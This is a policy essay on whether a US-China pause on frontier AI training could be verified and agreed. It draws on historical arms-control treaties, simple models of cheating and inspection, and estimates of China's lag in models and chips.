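The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, G is how much better off the state is with the new weapon than if the other side catches and punishes it, and k is the cost of trying. On the left, S is the value the agreement creates, which cheating puts at risk. τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ is the weight the state gives to the future.

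This example uses invented numbers, with S at 3, G at 10, k at 0.3 and δ close to 1. If λ is 0.25, monitoring has to catch at least 64 percent of attempts. If the weapon takes longer to build and λ is only 0.1, catching 15 percent is enough. AI requires a high detection rate because software can improve quickly and a lead might be decisive.

The agreement must also be safe for the state being inspected. If inspectors learned too much, their government might gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. Suppose inspectors had to read a rival's code to catch 64 percent of attempts to cheat, but any check that caught more than 50 percent revealed enough to plan an effective sabotage. Then no level of access would satisfy both sides, even though both would gain from the deal.

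American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons, but it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam feared that the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. He had reason to, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office responsible for concealing weapons also ran his personal security. If China refused to open a data centre, American officials could easily make the same mistake.

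Coe and Vaynman also find the trade-off in disputes between the great powers before the Second World War and between the superpowers after it. They selected these cases themselves, but the arms races involved account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Their model implies that if inspections exposed no other secrets, the two sides could always reach a deal, because inspectors with enough access would be certain to detect cheating. This limits how well the model applies to AI, because complete access to known laboratories would not reveal every small group of chips doing research elsewhere.

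### When soldiers and civilians share a data centre

A single data centre might hold a bank's records, an AI company's unreleased model and an army's logistics software. To check that nobody was training a stronger model there, inspectors might want to see how all the building's chips were being used. They could learn about the company's methods and the army's plans, and they would learn which building to attack in a war. China might find this harder to accept than the United States would, since a secretive state has more to lose from each visit. But American AI companies may have more valuable technical secrets, at least while they are ahead.

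*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy rely on them. Arms control has mostly failed where the uses look alike and the technology is widely used, as with drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and put AI in it. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of which systems they have, though a government could then respond only after the harm had occurred.

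Their argument fits limits on military AI better than it fits a pause. If a treaty banned all large training runs, inspectors would not have to know whether a run was for a bank or an army. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the years between the world wars, when governments struggled to limit tanks because factories could switch between civilian and military vehicles. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check, but the economic loss might have been too high. A pause is likewise easier to verify because it also stops valuable civilian work.

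Frontier training is also less widespread than AI in general. Like AI, nuclear technology is hard to sort into military and civilian uses, but Vaynman and Volpe found that states accepted intensive inspections because it was confined to a few places and activities. The largest training runs are similarly confined, though the research behind them is more widely spread.

### Narrower checks

Governments could reduce the exposure by asking inspectors to answer fewer questions, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the 1980s when they gave up on searching any site at any time. Inspectors could count chips and check cables without seeing any code. If they needed to test a model, *confidential computing* might let them do so without copying it. This technique keeps data hidden inside a chip while the chip runs a program that both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions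 soon but doubt that present chips could withstand attacks by a powerful state.

An independent body could also carry out the inspections and tell governments only whether a country had complied. This would help only if both sides trusted its staff, and the American infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives China a reason not to.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that a better AI tool for spotting violations in power readings would probably also be better at extracting a rival's secrets from them. Hiding more of the data would protect those secrets but leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand tougher inspections. The article therefore considers a more modest deal, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other but could still carry them out. Even this would put off a government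 that expected a decisive lead, because advance warning would help its rival.

Narrow checks are still a good answer to part of Coe and Vaynman's argument, because an inspector who confirms only that 10,000 chips are where they should be learns little about how to train a model. But the narrow checks that are ready now mostly cover chips and cables, and privacy-preserving methods for examining code and models have not yet been shown to withstand skilled attackers.

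### What money and political priority could fix

The cost of inspectors is unlikely to prevent verification, since Coe and Vaynman consider it negligible next to the costs of arming and war. To supply the missing tools, governments could fund secure processors, hire experts to try to break them, and build a shared data centre for checking records. Scher and Thiergart's estimates suggest that, if governments were determined, the first of these processors could be in use within about three years. Building equally strong protection into the AI chips themselves might take three to five.

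Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main US federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's has nearly $90 million. The American budget is less than 1/30,000 of what the largest cloud companies are expected to invest in 2026. Testing is not the same as verification, and intelligence agencies may be spending more in secret. But spending this low does not suggest that verification is the only obstacle to a pause.

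Each government also needs to know what its own companies are doing before it can reassure the other. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin. In China, several agencies share oversight. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but that no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside the laboratories. Both governments could close these gaps without a treaty. Progress between them has been slow. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that an emergency system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, which officials had discussed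 in September, was not yet operating.

Some gaps would remain even if both governments cooperated fully. They could find most of the older chips but never be sure they had found them all. They would have to decide which research to forbid, although nobody can reliably predict which ideas will make AI more capable. Private groups could still make discoveries with a handful of chips.

How much this matters depends on how long the pause lasts. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after ten years a given result would take about 59,000 times less compute, and limits on large data centres would restrict very little. If a ban cut research to a tenth of its current level, and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed would fall only by a factor of three over the same period. Progress might slow by less than that, and AI systems working as researchers could speed it up again. But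 even imperfect checks on research could keep limits on compute useful for years longer. For a pause of a year or two, checks on the largest data centres might be enough.

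## What do earlier agreements between rivals show?

Rivals have sometimes signed treaties they had long refused, and people who think a pause needs only political will can cite these cases. Those who blame rivalry can point to the many weapons that no treaty ever limited. To compare the cases fairly, it helps to ask what blocked an agreement in each, what changed before governments reached one, and whether the change was in leaders' aims or in power and technology.

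| Case | What stood in the way | What changed | Kind of change | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | Neither side would take the first risky step | Too little, and no agreement followed | None | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| **Partial Test Ban, 1963** | A dispute over inspections | Leaders wanted a deal after the Cuban missile crisis and left out underground tests | Mostly aims | Testing moved underground |
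| **Limits on strategic arms and missile defence, 1972** | Unequal arsenals and secrecy | The Soviet Union caught up, and satellites could count missiles | Mostly power and technology | Both sides added warheads |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | Moscow wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time | Washington gave up its programme, and Moscow dropped its condition | Mostly aims | Large secret Soviet violation |
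| **INF Treaty, 1987** | Soviet refusal of inspections, and a quarrel over missile defence | A new Soviet leader and a worsening economy | Disputed | 2,692 missiles destroyed |
| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | Cost to industry and scientific doubt | An ozone hole, substitutes and trade rules | Mostly technology and interests | Nearly all production of the chemicals ended |

### Who takes the first risk

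In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June, telling the commission's members that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running.

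Baruch had taken most of his plan from a report by American officials and scientists. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, and did not call for immediate punishment of violators. Baruch added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and wanted countries to destroy their bombs before working out controls, rather than after.

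Either order left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have lost its bombs before it could check on the Soviet Union. Even after the bombs were destroyed, American scientists would have known how to build more. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That reluctance contributed, but the order of the steps would have worried even a government willing to share control.

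Political will was doubtful too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was still debating. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that an extremely dangerous technology can lead to broad support for radical schemes to control it, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical". The plan is therefore weak evidence for either camp. Alarm had made an extraordinary idea official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, and advocates of a pause hope for a similar shift. But both obstacles remained, so we cannot tell from the plan's failure which of them prevented agreement.

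### Limiting only what the other side can see

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. The talks stalled over underground tests, because instruments could not always tell small ones from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three and suspected that the inspectors would be spies. That August the three governments signed a ban that left out underground tests and covered tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory.

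The technical dispute was still unsettled, so the main change was in what the leaders wanted. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Khrushchev and President Kennedy, and fallout in milk had alarmed the public in many countries. But the lack of inspections still determined which treaty they could sign. The two superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, almost all of them underground. France and China did not join, and China exploded its first nuclear bomb in 1964.

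A pause on the same pattern would cover large training runs and leave out research on algorithms. Governments could probably agree on it sooner than on anything broader, but developers would then have a strong reason to shift their effort to that research, much as the superpowers moved to underground tests.

The agreements of 1972 had a different origin. When President Johnson suggested limits on missile defences in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, answered that defences saved lives. The United States had far more long-range missiles at the time. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up, and satellites could photograph missile silos without permission. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that allowed each country two missile-defence sites, each with 100 interceptors, and a five-year agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Each side also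 promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

So power and technology had changed first. Neither country had to accept permanent inferiority or let in inspectors. The leaders still had to want a deal, though they had several reasons besides fear of war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims governments have in such talks: to reduce weapons, to make war less likely, and to gain an advantage. It uses the treaty on missile defence to show how the Nixon administration pursued all three together. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) adds that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their shared dominance. American and Chinese leaders might have a similar motive for keeping other countries away from the AI frontier, even if they did not believe that AI could kill everyone.

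The five-year agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 limited missile launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. Limits on training compute have the same weakness if algorithms keep improving, because developers could train more capable models with the same compute. The two countries' missile-defence treaty, signed the same year, lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller powers.

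### Seventeen years of undetected cheating

In November 1969 Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. This was a small sacrifice, since his advisers thought the weapons unreliable and the United States could deter attacks with nuclear ones. The Soviets later stopped insisting that a treaty also cover chemical weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

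Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

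Whistleblowers may not expose a secret AI project in time. Scher considers them one of the best ways to find such projects. But Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, had a huge staff, and its first senior defector came 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. In Gan's model of a pause, a government has only months to respond.

The violation had little effect on the balance of power, however, because the United States still had its nuclear deterrent. In the terms used earlier, q was close to 1 but L was small. Governments could accept a treaty that nobody could verify as long as being cheated would not be a disaster. They could not assume the same about an AI pause if they believed that a secret lead would be decisive.

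### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the hardest of these cases to interpret. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile aimed mostly at Western Europe. Ronald Reagan proposed in 1981 that neither side have missiles of this kind, but Moscow refused. It had also long rejected foreign inspections as spying. In 1983 the United States put its own missiles in Western Europe, and some could reach Soviet targets in about ten minutes. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he would accept cuts only as part of a package that included limits on Reagan's planned missile defences, and the talks collapsed.

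Fourteen months later the two men signed a treaty that banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Milestones*, the State Department's history of American diplomacy, calls it the first treaty to require extensive verification, including intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

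The world still had two superpowers with enormous arsenals, and no Soviet leader before Gorbachev had agreed to anything similar. Scholars such as Robert English therefore give much of the credit to Gorbachev and the "new thinkers" around him. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), he criticises explanations that leave out their influence.

The Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive give this view considerable support. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, urged him to separate the European missiles from the rest of the package, mainly because of American politics. The Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, who had two years left in office, and Yakovlev thought only a major Soviet initiative would get the administration to negotiate seriously. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would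 make its reforms look worse in Europe. The Politburo, the small group that ran the country, agreed the next day.

In April Gorbachev offered George Shultz, the American secretary of state, more inspection than Washington was prepared for. The Americans had proposed inspections at any time and place but had not expected Moscow to accept. They later settled for less, partly because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. Gorbachev also agreed to destroy 239 of the new Oka missiles, although the Soviets said their range was only 400 kilometres. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, count the Oka among the Soviet military's most advanced systems, and many officers never forgave Gorbachev for giving it up.

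### The case for economic decline

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that such accounts underrate how badly the Soviet economy was doing. They put military spending at 15 to 20 percent of Soviet output in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share. Soviet growth rates halved between 1975 and 1980. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made 8.7 million, a gap that worried Soviet generals because the next generation of weapons would depend on electronics. Western companies were also spreading research and production across many countries, while Soviet industry had to make almost everything within its own bloc.

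On this reading, the distribution of power was changing even though there were still two superpowers. A week before the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". At the summit where the INF treaty was signed, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, told Shultz that his country was in trouble and "that is why we made such a lopsided deal on INF".

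Brooks and Wohlforth also argue that if new ideas were what mattered, officials who rejected them should have drawn different conclusions from the same economic figures. Many of them did not. Yegor Ligachev and Nikolai Ryzhkov, two conservative members of the leadership, argued for larger concessions on the missiles. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in 1991, later said that the country had "absolutely" needed to get out of the Cold War. Akhromeyev killed himself when that coup failed, so he had hardly adopted Gorbachev's way of thinking. Hardliners objected to particular concessions but could not offer a convincing alternative to cutting back.

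Realist theory can account for this too. Wohlforth argues elsewhere that a declining power facing one stronger rival does best to appease it, as Moscow did. But realists mostly came up with this explanation afterwards, and the same theory might also have explained a Soviet refusal to make concessions.

The timing fits the economic explanation poorly. Politburo members already worried about decline between 1980 and 1984, but they did not offer a deal like this one. Gorbachev began by raising planned military spending for 1986 to 1990 and escalating the war in Afghanistan. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves date his radical turn to 1988, when it had become clear that his plan to speed up the economy had failed. He had signed the INF Treaty by then. The economy was getting worse while he negotiated, with the budget deficit rising from 2.4 percent of output in 1986 to 6.2 percent in 1987, but the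 worst came later. Destroying missiles the country had already paid for saved little money in itself, and the savings would come from avoiding the next round of the arms race.

The Soviet Union also had options other than reform or collapse. In a book reviewed in American Affairs, the historian Vladislav Zubok argues that Gorbachev's reforms brought down the Soviet system. The review describes that system in the 1980s as "lethargically stable", a phrase borrowed from another historian. If that is right, a more cautious leader could have kept the missiles and avoided collapse for years.

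The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth's (2002) reply to English, quotes him as accepting that economic decline was "clearly a necessary factor", though not a sufficient one. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that they never called the change inevitable, only the most likely response. They had also said in their first article that they could not account for every bargaining position.

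The two explanations plausibly account for different things. Decline gave any Soviet leader a reason to reduce the cost of the rivalry. It does less to explain why Moscow accepted these terms in 1987, with inspectors on Soviet soil and the Oka missile included, when an ordinary reformer could have bargained harder or waited for Reagan to leave. Suri, in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, similarly thinks that change on this scale takes both "personal will and propitious circumstances."

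The INF case therefore shows that a leader can accept inspections after a refusal that had looked permanent. But he had relatively little to lose by accepting them. Continuing the race was ruinously expensive, and nuclear weapons gave both countries what Brooks and Wohlforth call a margin of safety, so a few hidden missiles would not have left either defenceless. A Chinese or American leader asked to pause AI would have neither advantage if the industry were booming and a lead looked decisive.

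### When nobody knows what the rival wants

New leaders can open the way to a treaty even before their rivals trust them. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that such uncertainty probably made the INF Treaty possible. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't bother to negotiate, but if political change in the rival country makes it less sure, an agreement may be worth the risk, provided that monitoring is strict.

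An invented example shows why both parts are needed. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 with an honest rival and −5 with one that cheats. Strict monitoring subtracts 0.5 and reduces the loss from cheating from 5 to 1.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Value without monitoring | Value with strict monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | −4.2 | −1.1 |
| 50 percent | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Only the last combination beats having no agreement, which is worth 0, so neither monitoring nor a change of leader would have been enough alone. Vaynman's argument also means that the new leader need not be a known reformer, as long as the old certainty has gone. For AI, however, monitoring would have to greatly reduce the loss from cheating, and whether it could depends on how quickly inspectors could find a secret project.

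The treaty did not survive later changes of government. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in August 2019. By then China, which had never been a party to the treaty, had a large force of missiles in the range it banned.

### Changing what countries stand to lose

The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, had resisted controls, but in 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the treaty, and every country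 eventually joined.

Substitutes made it cheaper to give up CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol made it more expensive to stay out by restricting members' trade in the chemicals with non-members. From 1990, richer members also helped poorer ones with the cost. American officials had calculated that the benefit of preventing skin cancers would far exceed the cost of compliance. Above all, no government feared that a rival could conquer it by continuing to use CFCs, so cheating did not threaten any country's survival. Cheating could also be detected. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one CFC. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

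Parts of this could carry over to a pause. The MIRI draft would also use trade to pressure outsiders, by denying them chips. Hospitals and businesses could keep using existing AI systems, which would work a little like a substitute. But a government that wants to be stronger than its rival has no substitute for being ahead.

### The agreements that never happened

Five of the six cases here ended in a treaty, which is far from typical. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states, and the count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles. People remember Gorbachev and Reagan because they succeeded. Leaders who wanted limits but could not interest the other side are less well remembered. Johnson would have been among them if his successor had not signed a treaty on the same subject.

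The evidence on inspections has the same bias. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that, for each of three types of nuclear treaty, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems had serious ones. The paper offers "qualified optimism" about verifying AI treaties, at least where development needs a great deal of compute. But strong inspections exist only where governments accepted them, and the record leaves out violations that remain secret.

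David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its adversaries want to overturn it. The 1972 treaty on missile defence is evidence against this. The Soviet Union also wanted to change the world order, and it broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, as its foreign minister admitted in 1989. But it never built the nationwide missile defence that the treaty was meant to prevent. Such agreements are rare, but this is weaker evidence that they are impossible than it seems, because in many cases leaders on one or both sides never tried to reach one.

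### How AI compares

A pause could start with two participants, as the INF Treaty did, because the United States and China lead in frontier AI. It would soon have to include the countries close behind them, since each would have a reason to speed up while the leaders paused. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty among the leading nuclear powers did not stop France and China, which refused to sign it and later tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

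Earlier agreements between rivals offer better precedents for a treaty on chips than for a ban on research, because large data centres are easier to detect than work on algorithms. Large data centres used for training are more like missile silos, which outsiders can find and count, although they cannot tell from a distance what the chips are doing. Research on algorithms is closer to the Soviet germ laboratories, because it can be done at small sites that look civilian, and people can keep its secrets in their heads.

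Frontier AI is worth much more to civilians than anything the arms treaties restricted. The SS-20 missile, for example, had no civilian use. CFCs had a large market, but their makers could sell substitutes. A pause would therefore require governments to give up more civilian benefit than any of the six agreements did.

AI also advances faster than governments usually negotiate treaties. The test ban took about five years to negotiate, and the INF Treaty took six from Reagan's first offer, with a long break in the middle. Even in the quicker talks of 1969 to 1972, the two sides could not agree to ban multiple warheads. The United States began deploying these warheads in 1970, and they undid much of the effect of the limits on launchers. Frontier developers measure their leads in months, so a treaty with fixed technical limits could be out of date before the parties ratified it.

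The largest difference may be how much governments think a lead is worth. From the 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other regardless of who gained the next advantage, and every arms treaty in the table dates from that period. In 1946, the United States had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union lacked it and badly wanted it, and the talks on the Baruch Plan failed. If leaders come to see superintelligence as similarly decisive, those talks are the nearest precedent.

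In one way, a pause would be easier than Baruch's plan. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so the United States and China could agree not to build it without either giving up a weapon it already has. But in 1946 everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not do visible harm before governments try to control them. So the best time for a deal may come when few leaders feel they need one.

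## Is China racing for superintelligence, and would it agree to stop?

People who talk of an AI race with China often claim that China is close behind the United States, is trying to build superintelligence, and would never agree to stop. Any of these three claims could be true without the others. A country can build excellent models just to sell software, and a government that wants superintelligence might still accept a pause if it expected to lose the race.

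### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch gives each model a single score for overall ability. For each day, it measures how long ago an American model first beat the best Chinese score by more than one point. In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with about 145.3 points. The first American model to beat that by more than a point was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and was released on 16 April, so the gap was eight months.

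These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max runs from 140 to 153, which is wider than the gap between its score and that of the best American model at the time. The scores also cover only models that outsiders can test, so they don't show what laboratories in either country are running internally.

Estimates from 2026 differ on how far Chinese models lag behind the frontier. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the same model and another Chinese one four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But the institute tested narrow cyber tasks, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its warning that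 the gap is larger elsewhere.

In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one coding test, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the remaining gap at perhaps three to five months. The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, and notes that a preliminary, unofficial Epoch score puts it exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks.

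A gap in months can also shrink without Chinese models getting closer in ability. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the American frontier models are closed. In December 2025, Chinese models were eight months and nearly 9 points behind American ones. If the two comparisons are similar enough, the gap in ability hardly changed, and American developers covered it in half the time.

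### The gap in chips

China is much further behind in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. American controls on chip-making equipment make chips more expensive to produce in China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented. Chinese developers therefore prefer Western chips when they can get them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

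Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips China has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that suppliers sold to companies based in China, but not smuggled ones. Epoch also found that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled in through Malaysia. That would buy nearly 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

Chinese companies stay fairly close despite having so little compute, partly because they have good researchers and partly because they can learn from whoever is ahead. One method is *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This fits Kokotajlo's view that slowing the United States would slow China too. The seven-month gap therefore measures how quickly Chinese developers can follow, but it is a poor guide to how fast they would advance with nobody to copy.

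### Why a narrow gap cuts both ways

If China is only a few months behind, the United States would soon lose its lead by pausing alone. A small gap would also make a breakout from a pause agreement more dangerous. In Gan's example, catching up with a paused leader takes twice as long as the original gap, and an agreement needs a response window of at least 6.89 months. A seven-month gap would therefore give 14 months to respond, but a three-month gap would give only six, too few for the agreement to start.

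But a narrow gap also makes equal terms easier to accept. The United States has a smaller lead to give up, and China has less reason to gamble than the distant laggard in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

The gap could also affect the terms of an agreement. Finke suggests that if the leader is further ahead and mainly wants to reduce the risks from AI, it could accept conditions for ending the pause that reflect the danger more accurately, even if they are harder to verify. With rivals close behind, governments would probably want a condition that is simpler to check, such as a fixed date.

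### What China is trying to build

Chinese state plans mostly concern the use of AI. The main policy, "AI Plus", applies AI to industry, agriculture, healthcare, education, transport and public services, as The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* describes. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. He made four proposals for how countries should develop and govern AI, and none mentioned general intelligence or superintelligence.

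The heads of some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its goal was artificial general intelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called general intelligence only a starting point and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, more than $50 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Executives have commercial reasons to talk like this, but spending on that scale suggests Alibaba is serious.

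Analysts disagree about whether Chinese AI companies are aiming for the frontier. DW reports that these companies, short of the best chips, have concentrated on open models that are "good enough". Interconnects calls K3 a true frontier model and considers it the work of a lab following the familiar approach of scaling up data, algorithms and tools. Both can be right, since a company may aim for the frontier and still have to sell something cheaper in the meantime.

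Chinese companies' open release of their models is some evidence against a secret state race. Moonshot, for example, planned to publish K3's weights within two weeks of the model's launch. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from its best models would be unlikely to let a company give them away. But the evidence is limited, because Chinese leaders may consider today's models harmless and plan to keep later ones closed. Open release also suits a company with few chips, since its customers can run the model on their own hardware.

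China therefore has companies racing towards general intelligence and a government whose published plans are mainly about AI adoption. A government interested mainly in adoption would lose less from a pause than one counting on superintelligence, because factories and hospitals could continue to adopt existing models. It might also see less need for a pause, because officials who don't expect superintelligence soon have little reason to fear it.

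A pause would have to stop Alibaba and Moonshot, whatever the government's own aims. The state probably has the power to stop them, although the companies would object. Moonshot has told investors that it plans to list in Hong Kong, according to Zvi, and a pause would hurt the company's value.

### What China has proposed

In July 2025 the Chinese government published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan called for risk assessments, common technical standards, shared infrastructure and help for poorer countries, but did not propose a limit on AI capabilities. The government also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same time, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia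 among the founders. WAICO's purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, and nothing in the state news agency's summary suggests it could limit training or inspect data centres.

WAICO gives China influence over AI rules among developing countries. It is poorly suited to running a pause, which would mainly need the participation of the United States and the few other countries close to the frontier. It could still later help bring other states into an agreement.

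In his 2026 speech, Xi said that countries should build monitoring and emergency systems so that AI is "always under human control". This is compatible with a pause but doesn't imply one. In the next sentence he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. The Chinese leadership seems to think that safety and fast development belong together, while Amodei and others think development may have to slow down to become safe.

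Some Chinese scientists want firmer limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award for computer science, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton in proposing red lines for AI, including that systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and should not help people build weapons of mass destruction. If governments enforced the rule on self-improvement, it could stop some frontier research.

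Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit would see AI as comparable to nuclear war, partly because prominent AI figures from both countries have signed a statement comparing the two. But scientists' signatures are weak evidence of what China's leaders believe, since the leaders can listen to the scientists and still decide that growth matters more.

### The reply to calls for a slowdown

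On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Many newspapers reported this as a refusal to slow down.

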